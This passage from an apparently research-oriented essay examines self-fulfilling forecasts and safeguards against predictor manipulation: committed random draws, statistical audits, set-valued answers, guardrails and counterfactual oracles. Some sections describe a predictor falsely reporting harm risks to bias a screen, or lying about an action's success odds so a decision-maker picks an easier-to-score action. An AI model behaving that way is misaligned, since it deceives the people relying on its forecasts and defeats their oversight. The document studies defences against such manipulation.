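Commitment lets anyone check even a single draw. Before anyone computes the candidates, an outside body generates a random number U between 0 and 1 and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of it. The fingerprint does not reveal U, but it prevents the body from substituting another number later. The newspaper then publishes the list, the weights and the rule for applying U. With equal weights, for example, it prints 0.1 if U is below 1/3, 0.6 if U is between 1/3 and 2/3, and 0.9 otherwise. The outside body reveals U only after the newspaper has published these, and anyone can then check both the fingerprint and the result.

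The outside body must keep U secret until the list is final, because somebody who knew U while preparing the list could tell exactly how an omission would change the result. If U is 0.55, for example, the full list gives 0.6, but a list without 0.1 gives 0.9, because U is then in the upper half. If nobody trusts a single body, several can each commit to a number, and the newspaper can add the numbers and keep the part after the decimal point. That part is uniform if at least one of the numbers is uniform and independent of the others.

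A contributor who reveals last could withhold an unwelcome number, so the rules must specify in advance what happens if they do. The device also needs testing. When Gu and colleagues let models write code to generate random numbers, the software environment restarted in the same state each time and kept producing the same "random" result. Even a properly random draw cannot select a forecast that is missing from the list.

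### Other safeguards and their limits

Anyone who can reject the first result and ask for one more draw can bias the outcome. With equal weights, a person who favours runs will reject only 0.1, which raises the probability of a run from 0.533 to 0.678. A person who wants to avoid runs will reject 0.6 and 0.9, which lowers it to 0.389. Some draws will need repeating for good reasons, such as news that changes the bank's situation, but the newspaper can safely allow this only if it decides to redraw before anyone knows the result.

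**A separate search.** If ordinary code searches the estimated f for candidates, the model cannot omit one that its own estimates imply. But the code searches only the model's estimates of how depositors would react, so errors in those estimates carry over to the list of candidates.

**No training signal through the selection.** Training should not reward the network based on which forecast the separate code selects. Bengio and colleagues add that developers should not choose among saved versions of a model based on errors measured after deployment. This removes one incentive to distort the estimates, but the estimates could still be biased for other reasons. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their formal version of the requirement is hard to test or certify from a system's behaviour alone.

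**Independent estimates of f.** Three estimators that each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a candidate will all miss it one time in a thousand if their errors are independent, but one time in ten if they share the same flaw. Zhao and colleagues found both differing and shared errors when they asked six models to describe people with specified characteristics. GPT-4o produced 75 per cent men and Llama 4 produced 2.8 per cent, against a target of 49.5 per cent, so their errors would partly cancel. But all six models made heights much too uniform, with standard deviations below 6 centimetres instead of 10. The test concerned sampling, not reactions to forecasts, but it shows that agreement among models is weak evidence that they are right.

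**The newspaper can fix the wording**, using the same sentences every time and changing only the number. The estimates of f must then refer to that wording, including any mention of the draw. If somebody departs from it and the new wording raises the probability of a run by five percentage points, every forecast will be too low. The calibration record can reveal this error, because it affects forecasts that the newspaper actually prints. Detecting it at two standard errors would take about 80 to 360 cases, depending on the forecast. But the newspaper cannot control how other outlets present the figure, and their headlines may also change the reaction.

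### What statistics can detect

Suppose an auditor has a log of draws between 0.1 and 0.9 that were supposed to be equally likely, and wants to know whether 0.9 came up too often. The auditor uses a two-sided test that wrongly accuses a fair device 5 per cent of the time, and wants an 80 per cent chance of catching a biased one. If the true chance of drawing 0.9 is q, the number of draws needed is about

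(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(q(1 − q)))² / (q − 0.5)².

For q = 0.55, this is about 780 draws. Each percentage point of extra weight on 0.9 adds 0.8 points to the probability of a run, so by then there will have been about 31 more runs than with a fair device.

| True chance of drawing 0.9 | Draws needed | Extra runs in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 | 157 |
| 55% | 780 | 31 |
| 60% | 190 | 16 |
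| 75% | 29 | 6 |

A smaller bias therefore does more damage before the test is likely to detect it. An audit of only 100 draws would detect the 55 per cent device's bias about one time in six. Zhao and colleagues criticize an earlier study, which seemed to show that language models could match the requested distributions, for using only 100 samples per test.

The auditor needs the log of draws as well as the outcomes. If the auditor has only a record of which banks suffered runs, the same bias shows up as a rate of 54 per cent instead of 50, and detecting it takes about 1,220 banks.

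An overall frequency can also hide a severe bias in a few cases. A device that always picks 0.9 for one bank in ten, and is fair for the rest, also produces 0.9 about 55 per cent of the time. The auditor can test important groups of banks separately, but each group needs enough draws of its own.

None of these tests checks whether the list is complete. If an auditor knows that 0.1 belongs on it, eight draws without 0.1 are already suspicious, since a fair draw from three candidates would miss it eight times in a row only 4 per cent of the time. But an auditor who accepts the published list of 0.6 and 0.9 will see each come up about half the time, and will have no reason to suspect an omission however many draws there are.

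Many forecasts also concern events that happen only once, so there is no frequency to test. Anyone can still check whether the newspaper applied a committed random number to a published list by a published rule. Checking the list itself requires an independent estimate of how depositors would have reacted to the forecasts the newspaper did not print.

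## Fixed rules, set-valued answers and audited selection as alternatives to a draw

A random draw can keep a predictor from choosing among self-fulfilling forecasts. A rule written in advance can also do this, without weights or a random number. Two such rules are Heitzig's set-valued answers and the audited selection that Bengio and colleagues propose. Other researchers change the question so that it has only one right answer.

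### What it means for a set to come true

A credal set is a set of probabilities, such as "between 10 and 40 per cent", that a forecaster reports instead of a single number. People react to sets as they do to numbers, so let f(C) be the probability of the event after the forecaster announces the set C. A set with one member is an ordinary forecast. The empty set represents declining to answer, so f(∅) is the event's baseline probability.

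Heitzig gives three reasons why it is too weak to require only that f(C) lie in C, using the example of the startup for which 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 are self-fulfilling. First, the sets {0.1} and {0.9} both meet the requirement but have no member in common, so there is no smallest acceptable set, and somebody would have to choose between them. Second, the requirement doesn't account for readers who narrow the answer down. A founder who hears "between 10 and 40 per cent" may settle on 40 and act on that, and the answer gives her no reason not to. Third, the uninformative answer "between 0 and 100 per cent" always meets the requirement.

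Heitzig therefore asks for strong self-consistency:

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

Here C′ is any part of C that readers might adopt, including all of it or none of it. The equation requires that the resulting probability lie in C whichever part they adopt. It also requires that every probability in C result from some choice of C′, which keeps the forecaster from adding extra probabilities to be safe.

### Why there is always a smallest answer

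Let F(C) be the set of probabilities that readers can bring about by adopting some part of C. A set C is strongly self-consistent exactly when F(C) = C. A larger set has more parts to adopt, so enlarging C never shrinks F(C). By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, any map with this property has a smallest fixed point.

To prove this, call a set C self-contained if F(C) ⊆ C. The whole range from 0 to 1 is self-contained, so at least one such set exists. Let M be the intersection of all of them. Since M lies inside every self-contained C, F(M) lies inside F(C) and therefore inside C. This holds for every such C, so F(M) lies inside M. Applying F again shows that F(M) is itself self-contained, so M also lies inside F(M) and the two are equal. Every other fixed point is self-contained too and therefore includes M.

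Heitzig would report this smallest set. It always contains the baseline, so it is never empty, and it shrinks to a single number if nobody reacts to forecasts.

The theorem doesn't require continuity, so an answer exists even for the third bank, which has no self-fulfilling forecast. Suppose the central bank lends whenever the top of the announced range is 0.5 or more. Without a forecast it does not lend and a run is certain, so the answer must contain 1. Announcing 1 prevents the run, so the answer must also contain 0. The smallest consistent answer is {0, 1}, or "between 0 and 100 per cent" if the newspaper can print only ranges. No reader can make this answer false, but a depositor can't learn from it how likely a run is.

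To compute the smallest set, the forecaster starts with the empty set and applies F repeatedly. The steps may approach a value without ever reaching it, so the resulting set can omit the equilibrium to which repeated re-forecasting leads. Heitzig therefore allows only closed sets, which contain the limits of their own members. If the reaction changes continuously with the announced set, repeated application then leads to the smallest closed answer.

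### The startup worked through

In Heitzig's example, the reaction to a single number is

f(p) = p − (25/36)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(3p + 1),

and the baseline is 0.4. The founder reacts to a set according to its range, but ambiguity unsettles her and pulls the outcome towards the baseline. If the range has midpoint m and width w, then

f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) f(m) + 0.6w × 0.4.

The first step gives {0.4}, the result of saying nothing. The founder might adopt 0.4, which leads to 0.308, so the second step gives {0.308, 0.4}. This set has four possible readings:

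| What the founder adopts | Resulting chance of success |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.400 |
| 0.4 | 0.308 |
| 0.308 | 0.227 |
| both | 0.273 |

All four results go into the third set, which has up to sixteen readings, and the process continues in the same way. The final set contains every value from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus isolated points between 0.26 and 0.40, so it includes 0.1 but neither 0.8 nor 0.9. The baseline is below the unstable threshold of 0.8, so the process stays in the lower basin of attraction and never reaches the optimistic forecasts.

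Heitzig's even-handed variant prevents this by starting from the baseline and all the self-fulfilling forecasts together. It then returns the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains them, which here is the interval from 0.10 to 0.90. This treats the candidates alike but gives a much wider answer.

The two answers also lead to different chances of success. If the founder reacts to the whole range, she has a 22 per cent chance when the smaller set is announced and a 41 per cent chance when the even-handed one is. The size of the pull towards the baseline is assumed for illustration, so these figures show only that the choice of variant matters. Heitzig calls this choice a real modelling decision and leaves open which variant is better.

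### From the baseline to an equilibrium

A set with scattered points is awkward to publish, but the answer is often simple if the forecaster may report only intervals. Heitzig proves that the smallest consistent interval runs between the baseline a and p*, the fixed point that repeated re-forecasting from a leads to. The proof assumes that the reaction function is continuous and never falls as the forecast rises, and that the reaction to a range is never outside the reactions to its individual members.

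Any consistent interval contains the baseline a, and therefore also f(a), f(f(a)) and so on, and their limit p*. The interval between a and p* is enough, because f sends every number in it to a number in it. For the first bank, where the baseline is 0.3 and re-forecasting from there leads to 0.1, the newspaper would print "between 10 and 30 per cent".

The startup breaks the condition on ranges. Announcing "98 to 100 per cent" leads to a probability of 0.941, which is below the 0.945 to 0.950 that single figures in that range lead to. A direct check still gives the same interval as the theorem would, 0.10 to 0.40, because the ranges that break the condition lie far above 0.40.

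Heitzig rejects announcing the interval from the baseline to the nearest stable fixed point, because the resulting probability can fall outside it. Suppose a startup has a baseline of 60 per cent and the nearest stable forecast is 90 per cent. A founder who reads "60 to 90 per cent" and adopts the lower figure ends up with a 54 per cent chance.

A small change in the baseline can also change the interval rule's answer sharply. If the forecaster puts the startup's baseline at 0.79, the answer is "10 to 79 per cent", but at 0.81 it is "81 to 90 per cent". Telling these baselines apart at two standard errors takes about 1,600 cases with no published forecast. A predictor that supplies the baseline could therefore move the answer from one basin to the other with an error that is very hard to detect. The even-handed answer is 10 to 90 per cent for both baselines.

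The rule extends to questions with more than two outcomes, where the answers are convex regions instead of intervals. Heitzig shows that a fixed finite family of polytopes (flat-sided shapes) contains one within ε of any such region in d dimensions if a precision parameter k is at least 3d/ε. This guarantees that the computation ends, but it could take a long time. For an accuracy of 0.01 in three dimensions, k must be at least 900, and at k = 900 each side of a polytope can face in any of nearly six billion directions.

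### Selection by audited criteria

Bengio and colleagues accept that somebody has to choose and want the choice to be transparent. Their Requirement 5.19 covers every selection made outside the Predictor, including breaking ties between self-fulfilling forecasts. The Scaffold must follow explicit, audited criteria, such as the training objective, calibration on the fixed training data, standard tests, or how closely a forecast matches its own effect. It may also prefer the candidate that the Predictor estimates is less likely to lead to a specified harmful event. If no forecast is self-fulfilling, it can release the one that comes closest.

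Of these criteria, only predicted harm can break a tie between exact fixed points. The training objective, calibration and standard tests evaluate the Predictor, which is the same whichever candidate the Scaffold releases. Comparing each candidate with its own effect doesn't help either, because every exact fixed point matches perfectly.

The result then depends on the definition of harm. If the harmful event is the startup's failure, the rule selects 0.9. Suppose instead that the event is investors losing more than a million pounds, and that they invest ten million after a forecast of 0.8 or 0.9 but only half a million after 0.1. The rule now selects 0.1, because the investors can then lose at most half a million. Bengio and colleagues say that people have to define the harmful event and that this is very difficult.

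Their guardrail is a separate check on whether to publish a forecast at all. It compares the log-odds of harm if the forecast is published with the log-odds if it is withheld, and blocks publication if the increase reaches a threshold α. For the first bank, where the harm is a run, the risk is 0.3 if the forecast is withheld. Publishing a forecast of 0.1 lowers the log-odds, while publishing 0.6 raises them by 1.25 and 0.9 by 3.04. The check treats withholding as the cautious option, which Bengio and colleagues note is not always true.

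A criterion could also ignore consequences. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) suggest in a footnote to *The Scientist AI* picking the candidate that "commits the least about the future". If this means the forecast with the highest entropy, it selects 0.6 for the bank and 0.8 for the startup, which are both unstable. Restricting the choice to stable forecasts leaves 0.1 and 0.9 tied in both examples.

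### How the alternatives compare with a draw

For the startup, the procedures lead to very different chances of success:

| Procedure | What the founder reads | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | nothing | 0.40 |
| Equal draw | 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 | 0.60 |
| Draw by basin, uniform start | 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.26 |
| Smallest consistent interval | 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Even-handed set | 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.41 |
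| Least predicted harm, with failure as the harm | 0.9 | 0.90 |

Every procedure leaves something for people to decide. A draw needs weights and a tolerance, audited selection needs a definition of harm, and a set-valued answer needs a choice between variants and between families of sets. People can settle all of these before they see the candidates. But each procedure takes its estimates of f from a predictor, and set-valued answers require many more of them. A newspaper that prints whole percentages needs 101 estimates for single figures but 5,151 for ranges, and nobody has ever announced most of those ranges.

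A set is also less useful to someone who has to act. "Between 10 and 90 per cent" accurately describes the founder's position, and she can adopt the 90 and work accordingly. Heitzig regards this as proper because readers now make the choice. This is attractive when the answer has a single reader with a legitimate interest in the outcome.

A crowd of depositors is a harder case. Each depositor loses most by staying in while the others leave, so many may act on the top of the range. If all of them adopt 0.9, a run becomes 90 per cent likely, although no forecaster selected that figure and no depositor wanted it. Strong self-consistency covers readers who all settle on the same part of the answer, but it guarantees nothing if they settle on different parts. A single number has the advantage of giving everyone the same figure to act on.

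A draw gives the first bank a known chance of getting its worst candidate forecast, which is one in three if the candidates are weighted equally. A rule that selects the forecast with the least predicted harm avoids that candidate if the rule's estimates and definition of harm are sound.

If they are not, the rule makes the same mistake every time. This is the same trade-off as between a draw and a predictor that chooses for itself. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that an error makes the rule print 0.9 instead of 0.1 for all of a hundred similar banks. The rule causes 18 runs on average, compared with 53 for separate draws, but about 90 if the error occurs.

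People can also work out in advance what the newspaper will print under a deterministic rule. This makes auditing easier, since anyone with the same estimates can recompute the answer without trusting a random device. But it also helps people who want a particular answer. A startup's backers who know the interval rule need only push the baseline from 0.79 to 0.81, perhaps with a press campaign, to be sure of a favourable range. Speculators can place their bets before the newspaper prints anything, whereas under a draw they would know only the odds.

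Repeated use is a further problem for the guardrail because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, many individually acceptable releases can add up to a large risk. They therefore assume separately that the whole series of releases stays below a limit, and suggest dividing a fixed risk budget among the releases. A draw has the same weakness, because the selection measure does not track the harm done by earlier forecasts.

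### Screening out harmful forecasts before a draw

One compromise is to remove the dangerous candidates and draw from the rest. For the first bank, a guardrail threshold of α = 2 removes 0.9. An equal draw between 0.1 and 0.6 then gives a run probability of 0.35, compared with 0.533 for an equal draw among all three. With α = 1, only 0.1 is left, so no draw is needed.

In this example the harm is the event being forecast, so each candidate forecast is also an estimate of the risk of harm. Usually the harm is a more distant consequence, and somebody has to estimate its risk separately. Suppose the publisher wants to avoid a general credit crisis and excludes any forecast that carries more than a 5 per cent risk of one. The true risks are 2 per cent after 0.1, 4 per cent after 0.6 and 6 per cent after 0.9. An accurate screen removes 0.9, and the run probability is 0.35. A predictor that favours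 runs could report a risk of 6 per cent for 0.1, on the ground that calm depositors let weak banks grow, and 4.9 per cent for 0.9. The screen would then remove 0.1, leaving 0.6 and 0.9, and the run probability would be 0.75.

Whoever controls the screen can leave any non-empty subset of the list. Three candidates have seven such subsets, and an equal-weight draw from each gives run probabilities of 0.1, 0.35, 0.5, 0.533, 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9. The predictor could achieve the same lowest and highest values by choosing the forecast itself. Screening with the predictor's own estimates can therefore restore all the influence that the draw took away from it.

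Limiting exclusions reduces this influence. If the screen may remove only one of the three candidates, the run probability stays between 0.35 and 0.75. But if two candidates are dangerous, one of them remains in the draw.

Heitzig suggests using a set of harm probabilities and judging each forecast by the highest. This makes the screen more cautious when the estimates are uncertain. A forecast that passes at the lowest probability but fails at the highest could go to a person. But a predictor could still get a forecast excluded by overstating the uncertainty about it.

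Bengio and colleagues argue for trusting the harm estimates on the grounds that a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, which few of the possible Predictors do. Their example is a chatbot that would harm a hundred users only if the guardrail wrongly passed a hundred messages to each. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 errors would be 10 to the power of −20,000. They stress that real errors need not be independent.

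This argument applies much less well to a screen before a single draw, because it concerns harms that require many errors or very large ones. In the credit-crisis example, two errors of a few percentage points were enough to reverse the screen's result. The argument is more convincing for a long campaign of steering than for a single high-stakes forecast.

### Forecasts that depend on an action

Conditional forecasts, which gave the third bank correct answers again, can also spare the forecaster from choosing among several correct ones. The forecaster states what will happen under each action someone might take, and the person who asked compares the actions and chooses one.

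A single predictor has a reason to distort that choice. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example by Othman and Sandholm in which one action succeeds with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25. If the predictor is honest, a decision-maker who wants success takes the first action, and the predictor's expected logarithmic score is −0.693. If the predictor falsely reports 0.2 for the first action, the decision-maker takes the second, which is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.562. The lie is not discovered because the first action is never taken. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can remove this incentive for a single predictor if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best.

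Hudson proposes asking two or more predictors and rewarding each with its own score minus the average score of the others. An action that is easier to predict raises every score equally, so no predictor benefits from steering the decision-maker towards it. The decision-maker also believes the most favourable forecast for each action. Suppose one predictor reports 0.2 for the first action and the other reports its honest forecast of 0.5. The decision-maker takes the first action, and the predictors score −0.916 and −0.693 respectively, so the second gains 0.223 and the first loses the same amount. If both had reported 0.2, either could have gained 0.223 by reporting 0.5 instead.

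Hudson proves that in every equilibrium of this arrangement, the decision-maker takes the action that is truly best by their own preferences, and all the forecasts for that action are correct. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. The result assumes that the predictors all know the true probabilities. A predictor that is better informed about a particular action can expect to outscore the others on it, and so may have an incentive to get the decision-maker to take it.

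Hudson also tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained without competition became more accurate about whichever action the decision-maker chose, but less accurate about the actions overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. Models trained on the zero-sum score kept improving on all three measures. In a second experiment, zero-sum training removed manipulation that a model had already learned. The simulated decision-maker was a simple formula, so the results show the mechanism can work in training, but not how well it would work with people.

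The more serious objection for public forecasts is that the list of actions must be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a professor asks which restaurant to choose for lunch without listing the dishes, and a forecast that the meal will disappoint may lead the professor to order a cheaper dish. A longer list reduces this influence, and repeated halving can search a million actions in about 20 comparisons. But the approach requires somebody who can choose the action, so it can apply to the central bank's decision whether to lend to the third bank but not to the number of depositors who withdraw from the first bank, which nobody decides.

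Hudson's method could help a publisher who wants to screen before a draw. It allows the decision-maker to choose at random among only the acceptable actions, and under some conditions the predictors then report honestly about every action that might be chosen. In equilibrium, the decision-maker excludes the same actions as someone who knew the truth would. Competition between predictors could therefore keep the screening accurate, at least when the choice is among actions and the predictors have the same information.

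### Forecasts made as if nobody would read them

A forecaster can also estimate how likely the event would be if nobody read the forecast. The only correct forecast is then 0.3 for the first bank and 0.4 for the startup.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes how to train a predictor, called a counterfactual oracle, to forecast what would happen if nobody saw its answer. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the prediction automatically. At all other times, the predictor receives a reward of zero and shuts down before people see its answer. Only hidden answers can earn a reward, so the predictor does best by forecasting accurately for those cases and gains nothing by influencing readers.

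However, the answer may be wrong once people read it, as 0.3 is for the first bank. Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same kind of error in a simulation with 26 fictional companies. If people read the forecast, a company's profit was 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the predicted profit. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The self-fulfilling forecast for that company would have been 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The prediction error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones.

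Heitzig objects that the question has a false premise. People who ask for a forecast know they will read it, but the answer describes a world in which it stays hidden. The method also limits what people can ask. An automatic system must be able to measure the outcome. After a hidden answer, nobody may put the same question to a second oracle, because the first oracle would then have to predict the effects of the second one's answer. Asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if doctors will give the treatment when the answer stays hidden.

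For warnings, the false premise can be an advantage. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. It also proposes a design that hides answers only inside the system's planning model, so the system never has to withhold a real answer. A newspaper could print that, if it published no forecast, the bank would face a 30 per cent chance of a run. This stays true whatever readers do, and regulators can act on it. But it does not tell a depositor how likely a run is now that everyone has read the newspaper.
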